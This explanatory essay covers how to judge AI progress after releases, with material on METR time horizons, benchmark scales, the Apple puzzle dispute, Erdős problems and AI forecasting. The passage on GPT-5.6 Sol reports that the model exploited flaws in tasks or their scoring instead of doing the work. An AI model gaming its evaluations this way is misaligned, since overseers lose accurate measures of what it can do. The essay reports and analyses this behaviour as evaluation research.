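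Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, noted that the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores and wrote that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". But clustering shows only that the companies are close to one another, and they could all be improving quickly. Obsolete points out that President Trump decided soon afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, though the timing doesn't show that GPT-5's reception influenced the decision.

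### Working out a baseline for GPT-5

Anyone could have set a numerical expectation before the launch. Simple extrapolations have often matched or beaten human forecasters, so they are a sensible starting point even for people who plan to depart from them. METR had evaluated GPT-5 before its release (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025), so the result was available at once.

The first step is to choose a measure. METR's time horizon was suitable in August 2025 because it covered many models and could still measure more capable ones. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the verdict applies to that kind of work and not to writing or medicine, for example.

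The next choice is how far back the past results should go. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fitted a line to models from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days. Using only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days. Going further back supplies more data but makes the estimate slower to reflect a change in pace.

The extrapolation itself takes one line of arithmetic:

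predicted horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time)

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 113 days before GPT-5. In the table that METR published in January 2026, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, 113 days is 0.55 of a doubling, which multiplies the horizon by 1.46, so the baseline for GPT-5 is about 177 minutes.

The prediction needs a range because its inputs are uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, moves the prediction only between 168 and 194 minutes. The measurement of o3 is much less certain, and its interval of 74 to 201 minutes gives predictions from 108 to 293 minutes. That range is probably too wide for comparing two models, because their errors tend to go in the same direction. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI systems, every model's measured horizon will be too long, but the ratio between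 two models will be less affected.

One should look at the result only after setting the expectation. GPT-5 was measured at 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480. That is about a fifth above the prediction and well within the expected range.

However, this calculation is slightly unfair, because METR finished the January table's set of tasks months after GPT-5 came out. A fair test of what people could have expected in August 2025 has to use the older tasks. On those, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes (METR announced 2 hours 17 minutes; the difference is rounding).

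| METR's tasks | Assumption | o3 (minutes) | Prediction for GPT-5 | GPT-5 as measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Doubling every 207 days | 121 | 177 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| August 2025 | Doubling every 207 days | 94 | 137 | 138 (68 to 281) |
| August 2025 | Doubling every 143 days | 94 | 163 | 138 (68 to 281) |
| August 2025 | Doubling every 60 days | 94 | 347 | 138 (68 to 281) |
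| August 2025 | No progress since o3 | 94 | 94 | 138 (68 to 281) |

The prediction of 137 minutes was close to the result of 138 partly by luck. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives o3 about 110 minutes, and a prediction starting from that figure would have been 161. The paper also found that o3 was already above the long-run line, so a prediction starting from the line would have been lower. GPT-5's lead over o3 was 47% on the older tasks and 77% on the newer ones, so the same release could look ordinary or strong depending on the tasks chosen.

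The last row weakens the claim that GPT-5 proved progress was continuing. A horizon of 94 minutes lies well within GPT-5's interval, so this measurement alone could not rule out a stall since April. GPT-5's gain over o3 is more believable than their overlapping intervals suggest, because the errors in the two estimates are correlated, but 113 days is a short time to test a trend in which the horizon doubles every 207 days. A result on the trend line should change a forecast only slightly.

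The result did count against very fast progress. OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024 had led some people to think that reasoning models might improve extraordinarily fast during 2025. Wildeford argues that if they were right, GPT-5 should have been a large improvement. In the table, a doubling every 60 days would have put GPT-5 at 347 minutes, above the top of the interval.

Wildeford's own model had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. His post gives the forecast and the result together, so it doesn't show that he made the forecast before seeing the result. But he also checked several other benchmarks and found small gains in line with earlier trends. GPT-5 still trailed Claude Opus 4.1 on one software benchmark and Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. He warns that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks with easily checked answers. Newer training methods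 help most with those tasks, so the scores may overstate progress on other tasks.

### What followed

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming. METR estimated its horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and described the result as on trend. The estimate was slightly below the 195 minutes expected if the horizon had doubled every 207 days since GPT-5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same month, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the older tasks. That was twice GPT-5's horizon less than four months after GPT-5's release, though METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was very wide.

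The larger jump came in spring 2026. If GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes had doubled every 207 days, it would have reached about 8 hours by April 2026. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Anyone who concluded from GPT-5 that AI progress in general had stalled was wrong by then, at least for the work METR tests. Newport's argument about pre-training is harder to judge, because you can't tell from a time horizon which method a company used to lengthen it.

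### One model, several trends

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. This time many people feared that progress had suddenly accelerated. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes many alarmed posts after METR published its result, and even the usually sober Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" METR's graph. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed earlier excitement over the model's hacking abilities as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results.

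Marcus responded to the alarm by comparing Mythos with the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Crediting the technology writer Ramez Naam, he said Mythos was not off trend, though Epoch had not yet published an official score. Benjamin Todd also reported that outside estimates put Mythos on trend, but that it made about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably includes more benchmarks. A commenter replied that both estimates used the same data from Anthropic. If so, they aren't independent evidence, and the disagreement comes from how people analysed the data.

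The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a different conclusion about a narrower subject, models' ability to find and exploit security weaknesses in computer systems. It tests models on these tasks and estimates their 80% time horizons. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

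AISI could not tell how far above the trend the two models were. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time. When a model never fails the longest tasks, the test can show that it is very good but not where it would begin to fail. AISI therefore left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. It did have some evidence from outside this set of tasks. In simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks, a later version of Mythos completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

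AISI also examined METR's data on software tasks. Excluding Mythos, the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos barely changed the doubling time, to 4.0 months.

These findings can all be true. An index that averages many subjects will barely move if a model makes an unusual gain in only one of them, and a cybersecurity test won't show slow progress in the others. The claim "Mythos is above trend" is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure and the trend, as in "Mythos is above AISI's February trend on its cyber tasks", which people can check. It is best to choose the measure before the release, because afterwards almost anyone can find one that supports the verdict they wanted.

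### Percentages, odds and doublings

The scale on which people plot scores can also determine how they judge a release. Alex Wilkins, a journalist at *New Scientist*, had written that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked for examples, he mentioned HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. GPT-4 had gained 67 percentage points, which left only 33, so no later model could have gained as much.

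Odds give a better sense of such changes. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. GPT-4 had odds of about 2 to 1 on HumanEval and GPT-5 had odds of about 14 to 1, a sevenfold improvement. Taking the logarithm turns equal multiplications of the odds into equal steps:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The log-odds of a score are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:49 to 1:24, and so does a rise from 10% to 20%, from 1:9 to 1:4. The log-odds rise by 0.71 and 0.81, so the two gains are similar even though the first is much smaller in percentage points. Epoch AI cautions that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%, and in log-odds the first gain is almost four times as large.

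One reason to expect log-odds to move more steadily than percentages comes from how METR estimates time horizons. It assumes that a model's log-odds of success on a task depend on the logarithm of the model's horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. If the horizon keeps doubling at regular intervals, the log-odds on any given task rise in equal steps, as long as success falls off with length in the same way for every model. The percentage follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the relation holds only approximately for a total score.

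FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, shows both the value and the limits of this scale. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026. A straight line through those two points rises 4.3 percentage points a month and reaches 65% in September 2026, while a line in log-odds reaches 74%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that month. The log-odds line came closer but was still far too low, and would not have reached 97.6% until mid-2027.

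The comparison is not quite fair, because Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in June, and mistakes in the original problems may have made the earlier scores too low. A line drawn through two points also can't show how much scores usually scatter around it, so neither prediction came with a believable range. Log-odds are least reliable near 0% and 100%, where one lucky guess or faulty answer key can change them a lot. A score of 0%, such as GPT-3's on HumanEval, has no finite log-odds.

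People also underestimate steady doubling when they extend it by intuition. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series, shown as numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below 10% of the correct value. People did worse when the growth was faster, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

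Suppose a model's horizon is 10 minutes and doubles every seven months. Someone who expects it to gain another 10 minutes every seven months will predict 60 minutes after five such periods, when the right answer is 320. They will keep being surprised by how capable new releases are, even if the trend never changes. This bias doesn't explain the reaction to GPT-5, which was disappointment. The experiments also had a correct answer because the growth continued by design. AI progress isn't guaranteed to continue at the same rate, so a person who expects less than the doubling implies may have a good reason.

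Charts help only if readers know which kind of axis they use. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, but as a steepening curve on an ordinary axis. One reader of Marcus's newsletter mistakenly wrote that METR's gains would look steady and incremental on an ordinary axis. In METR's January 2026 table, two versions of GPT-4 have horizons of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes. On an ordinary axis tall enough to show Opus 4.5, GPT-4 would be almost indistinguishable from zero.

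### When a trend is a poor guide

A trend line fitted to a few data points can look more certain than it is. METR's first suggestion that progress had sped up in 2024 rested on six data points, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*. It held up, but so few points could easily have been misleading. A simple check is to leave out one model at a time and fit the line again. When AISI did this with the models before Mythos, its 4.7-month doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend. The check can't show whether all the models, or the tasks, were unusual in the same way.

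Tests that have become too easy can make percentage scores seem to stall, as on MMLU. They also make time horizons hard to estimate, because a model that rarely fails could have a horizon slightly beyond the longest tasks or far beyond them. For the January 2026 table, METR raised its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR (2026) soon described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the figure for Mythos supports the claim that its horizon is much longer than GPT-5's, but not an exact new doubling time.

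A recent change of pace matters more the further ahead one forecasts. For GPT-5, replacing a 207-day doubling with a 143-day one moved the prediction from 137 minutes to 163, a difference METR could barely have detected. The choice matters much more when predicting when the horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, the 207-day doubling gives September 2028. METR's January 2026 estimates give August 2027 based on models since 2023 (a 131-day doubling) and December 2026 based on models since 2024 alone (89 days). Reporting only one of these dates hides most of the uncertainty.

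Knowing why the pace changed can help you choose between them. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. It expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of computing spending. That is plausible, because a budget that is already large can't multiply many more times. But METR has seen no slowdown so far in the data it has fitted, and it has chosen not to fit a curve that levels off. The early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

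Even a well-measured trend covers only the kind of task it was measured on. When METR's graph first appeared in 2025, people inferred that AI would soon do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks longer than an hour. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised METR's technical report as careful but objected that the publicity for it left out the qualifications. The report found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, such as those with a changing environment or limited resources, but were improving on them at a similar rate. A forecaster could therefore reasonably use METR's doubling time for messy tasks, but would need to measure the starting point separately.

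## What the first weeks of evidence can and cannot show

A baseline helps only if the evidence after a release is good enough to compare with it. That evidence usually arrives in the same order. The developer publishes a demonstration and its own scores on the first day, and users post their experiences within hours. Independent testers report over the next days or weeks, and other people reproduce the important results months later, if at all. Early evidence can prove that a system has done something, but it's much worse at showing how often the system will do it again or what it can't do.

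### From demonstrations to replication

A demonstration shows that the system did something at least once, under conditions the developer chose. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a man's hands and chat with him about his drawings and tricks. Google acknowledged that it had shortened the delays and prompted the model with still images and written text. Gemini could interpret the pictures, but the conversation viewers thought they saw had not taken place.

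Demonstrations are much stronger evidence when anyone can check the result. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials, and said he had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find it. Other mathematicians can check the counterexample by calculation, whoever found it, but they can't learn from the calculation how much of the work Claude did.

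The developer's own scores cover a wider range of tasks, but the developer chooses the benchmarks, the settings and the models to compare against. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, it published a chart showing the model above OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics competition. Grok 3's highest scores came from answering each question 64 times and taking the most common answer, and the chart left out o3-mini's score under the same method. When only the first answer counted, o3-mini at its highest setting scored higher than Grok 3.

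Users try tasks that no benchmark covers, so their anecdotes can reveal unexpected strengths and faults, but they are a poor guide to how common those faults are. Suppose 100,000 people each give Larch ten ledgers and it fails on 1% of them. Users then have 10,000 failures to post, and few will bother to post the 990,000 successes. Early problems may also come from the launch rather than the model, as when OpenAI's software for choosing between a faster and a slower model broke on GPT-5's first day.

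Independent testers fix the tasks in advance and report failures as well as successes. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in early October, with 24 hours each and no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised answers, and a wrong answer scored lower than no answer. The results came out about six weeks after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested.

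Even an independent test may evaluate a different version of a model from the one released to the public. In April 2025 Meta gave LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation. It ranked second, but the publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

Replication means other people get the same result, ideally on new material. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an evidence review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a language-model system that slightly beat a human crowd on 177 questions about past events. An informal rerun on different questions did not reproduce the result.

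### Why one success can outweigh many failures

One checked success proves that Larch can reconcile a ledger with a missing invoice under those conditions, however often it failed before. Failures prove much less, partly because of chance. If Larch succeeds on a fraction p of attempts, then:

chance of n failures in a row = (1 − p)^n

A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. A tester would need to see about sixty straight failures before a 5% success rate looked implausible. Running more trials guards only against bad luck. A confusing prompt, a tool missing from the harness or a low effort setting may cause every failure, even in a thousand attempts.

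However, a single success doesn't show that the system is reliable. Whether unreliability matters depends on how easily people can check the answers. A model that proves one theorem in fifty attempts is useful if software can discard the 49 bad proofs, but a bookkeeper who has to check fifty sets of accounts to find the right one would be better off without the model.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter faced the problem of interpreting failures in June 2022, when he published in *The Economist* some nonsense questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 replied that they typically eat toast and fruit. It also gave a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

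*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, soon repeated the questions but told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to any that were nonsense. GPT-3 then flagged them, though the instruction was a large hint. It had learned to continue a text plausibly, and a serious question in a text usually gets a serious answer, so by default it answered nonsense questions as if they made sense. Hofstadter had shown how GPT-3 behaved without such a warning, which matters to ordinary users, but not that it couldn't tell sense from nonsense.

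Later models less often needed a warning that a question might be absurd. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, rejected many absurd premises without one, although users caught an early version naming a record holder for crossing the English Channel on foot. In a mid-2023 interview, Hofstadter said that recent systems had shaken some of his core beliefs and frightened him.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

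In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, set off a longer argument about what models' failures mean. It tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs needs at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that size they also began to reason for less time, although they had room for more, and giving them the solution method hardly helped. Many readers took this as proof that the models couldn't really reason.

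The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came from Alex Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author. He made three main objections:

- The largest Hanoi puzzles needed longer answers than the models could print.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat, had no solution, and Apple had scored the models as failing them.
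- When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, instead of the moves themselves, models could write it.

Lawsen later said that he had written the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but his second objection was correct. His first explains only part of the result. Apple allowed the models 64,000 tokens, the short chunks of text in which they write. If one move takes about ten tokens, the 8,191 moves needed for 13 discs take about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. But the models were already failing at eight to ten discs. Eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning.

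Marcus and others who defended the Apple paper replied that a system is still unreliable if it can write out a familiar program but can't carry out the steps. That is a fair point about reliability, but in making it they give up the stronger claim that the models have no way of solving the puzzle.

Later experiments supported parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer no longer mattered. The models still had trouble at around eight discs, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of people when a solution existed. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the model the strategy, had it work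 out one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers.

The Apple paper correctly found that those models lost track during long sequences of simple steps when they worked alone. It was wrong to infer from this that language models could not do such tasks, because a small model with a different harness completed a puzzle thousands of times longer.

### The Erdős problems

People can misread successes as badly as failures. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand conjectures when he died in 1996, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website. The list mixes famous questions with others that hardly anyone has tried. Bloom hoped modern methods would clear up the more obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

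In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten of the Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which the site listed as "open" only because Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

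Some of the criticism went too far and understated what GPT-5 had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". Finding a paper that the keeper of the list had missed is useful work, and GPT-5 had done it ten times. Weil was wrong to present this success at literature search as evidence that the model had proved theorems.

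Models began producing new proofs within three months. On 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem #728. A second AI tool, Aristotle, fixed some minor errors and translated the proof into Lean, a formal language in which software checks every logical step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some feedback, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports. He also warned that a problem may have stayed open for fifty years because nobody had seriously tried to solve it.

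Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that AI tools had helped to settle around 100 of the problems by February, and had produced an original proof in at least two cases. Failures got much less attention. In a database of attempts described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, only 1% to 2% succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

The first undoubtedly important result came in May. In 1946, Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit, using methods from a different branch of mathematics. Spektrum's *KI als Inspiration* reports that Bloom and his colleagues then used the same approach to refute a 1974 Erdős conjecture. The model's result came seven months after Bloom corrected Weil's false claim that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems,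 and it settled a far better-known problem.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news report on the work, adds that a much simpler agent solved the same nine problems, though at greater cost on the hardest. But the researchers chose those nine for the test because AlphaProof Nexus had already solved them, so the comparison can't show how many of the 353 the simpler agent would have solved.

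Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set out to measure success rates properly. They list five weaknesses of announced breakthroughs, the first four of which come from Tao:

- Developers announce successes but not failures.
- They often don't disclose what the attempts cost.
- Outsiders can't tell how much a human guided the model.
- The solution may already have existed in the model's training data.
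- Nobody has tried different models on the same problems.

Bloom picked 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and each of five models had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none. This design fixes every weakness except the one about training data. But two successes against none is weak evidence for ranking the models.

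The success rates for January's attempts, AlphaProof Nexus and Astra all fall between 1% and 3%. These similar rates don't show that nothing improved, because the problems were different. Solved problems leave the list, so the remaining ones tend to be harder, and Bloom deliberately chose difficult ones for his test.

A much larger claim came in November, when the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic had reportedly used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A newsletter report is not enough to settle such a claim. Lean can check a proof that no person could read, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. AlphaProof Nexus found errors in formal versions of published statements.

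### One model, several scores

Astra scored 3% on Bloom's open problems but solved seven of First Proof's ten problems. First Proof used problems that mathematicians had already solved in 12 pages or fewer. The claim that Astra can do research mathematics therefore holds for many problems with fairly short proofs, but for very few of Bloom's.

Results also depend on the harness and the budget. Astra working alone cost $36 for First Proof's whole set. ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine problems but cost $1,888, more than fifty times as much. Astra's result alone is the better one for comparing models, but ProofCouncil's matters more to someone who badly needs a proof and has the money.

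Likewise, Astra's 62.7% score on ARC-AGI-3 is the one to use for comparing models, but the 99.9% score is the relevant one for deciding whether any AI system can learn the benchmark's games, because one verified success under any disclosed conditions is enough to show that one can.

Cheating made an even larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. In June 2026 METR found many runs in which Sol had exploited a flaw in a task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. At METR's January doubling time of 131 days, the gap between the lowest and highest equals about twenty months of progress.

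None of the three ways of counting these runs is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out would overstate Sol's ability if it cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do, because many of its failures would be removed. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and two of them are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which it calls its measurements unreliable. It is therefore misleading to report that Sol has a time horizon of 71 hours without stating how the cheating runs were counted.

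### Do AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters?

The evidence on AI forecasting changed several times during 2026. Earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters mostly came from backtesting, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened. The model may have seen the outcome in training or may find it in a search, a problem called leakage. One system, AIA Forecaster, had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. They also tested the system on 64 live questions, but said these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

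Asking about the future avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute does this on ForecastBench, a leaderboard that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Early in 2026, superforecasters still led. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, they were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on the market questions.

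That lead disappeared within months. AI systems matched the superforecasters on data questions in May. On 2 July *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, declared the matter settled. Later that month the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had also passed the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard for data questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Until very recently, only one had.

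FRI's wording was careful. For Cassi's system, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so two equally good forecasters would quite often show a gap that large by chance. The test didn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one. Several other systems had p-values of around 0.15.

Good Judgment had made three objections to such comparisons in the winter:

- The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, so the comparison with newer AI forecasts depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.
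- Many of the questions favour systems that can process a lot of data.
- With so many systems in the running, one may come out on top by luck.

Good Judgment sells the forecasts of professional superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that AI can replace them, but its objections are sound. FRI itself says that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Simple arithmetic supports the third objection. If twenty inferior systems each have an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, there is a 64% chance that at least one will win.

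*The copier line*, a re-analysis of the ForecastBench data, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse on market questions than the current market price, which they could see. None demonstrably beat it. A program that only copied the price would have outscored most forecasters, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

Metaculus compares AI systems with its professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, more directly. It gives both the same questions during the same season and hides the Pros' forecasts from the AI systems. It picks the ten best AI systems by their results on other questions, so they can't qualify by getting lucky on the shared ones. The Pro team and the AI team then each submit a combined forecast. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

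| Season | AI team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Anyone judging by the first four seasons could have concluded that AI was falling further behind. As late as May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* said that the Pros had won each season by a large margin. This accurately summarized the published results, but the latest of them was almost a year old. By then, nearly all the spring questions had been settled, and the AI team had almost caught up. Readers learned this only in September, from Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026).

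Metaculus (2026) had also projected in February that AI systems could surpass the Pros by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that this projection applied to simple systems that run one model with a standard prompt. The near tie in spring came from specialised systems that search for news and combine many forecasts. The projection could still prove correct, but a reader of the press release would have expected the Pros to stay well ahead for another year.

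Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, and that others came second and fifth. The cup has about fifty questions, so its results involve a lot of luck and are weaker evidence than the team comparison. By 19 November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was saying that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions.

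Metaculus's results for the summer season came out on 1 December. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the Pros won by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros beat every individual AI system, compared with nine in the spring. It is therefore reasonable to say that the best AI systems equal the Pros on questions that resolve within a few months, but this evidence doesn't show that they beat them.

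The Pros may use AI tools themselves, so the AI team is not competing with unaided humans. Only the best AI systems did this well, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

Some forecasters changed their minds as the evidence came in. Telling the Future (2026) is by a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, and a year later that they were close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he and Good Judgment have interests in opposite answers. Readers can discount both views and still draw a conclusion from Metaculus's scores.

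### What to check, and when

In the first week, most of the work is finding out what people actually did:

- Is the system that produced the result the one people can use?
- How many attempts did it make, at what cost, in which harness, and did its rivals get the same?
- If it succeeded, has anyone outside the company checked the output and searched for an earlier solution?
- If it failed, does it still fail with a clearer prompt, more effort and any launch faults fixed?

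After a month, independent results should be available for at least some of the claims:

- Who chose the tasks, and did they choose them before seeing the results?
- Do the testers report every attempt, including failures and suspected cheating?
- Would another reasonable way of counting reverse the verdict?
- Has anyone corrected or withdrawn the original claim?

After six months, there has been time for others to repeat the work and for newer models to come out:

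- Does the result hold on new tasks that the system can't have seen?
- Has a newer model or a better harness done what the first one couldn't?
- Is the latest published comparison recent, or does it describe systems from a year ago?

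## How accurate experts, trained forecasters and company leaders have been

Most people can't test a new AI system thoroughly, so they have to decide whose forecasts to believe. Several groups now have public track records. In recent years, AI researchers and superforecasters have mostly expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, and the superforecasters have usually been further off. The heads of AI companies have tended to promise things by dates that turned out to be too early. Every group has done much worse on some kinds of question than on others, and on several questions, simply extending the past trend would have been more accurate than most of their forecasts.

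### A tournament that ended just before ChatGPT

The best direct comparison of experts with superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and the developments that might lead to them. They worked in four stages and could earn rewards both for accurate predictions and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

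So far 38 of the 172 questions have known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the AI results surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
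| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

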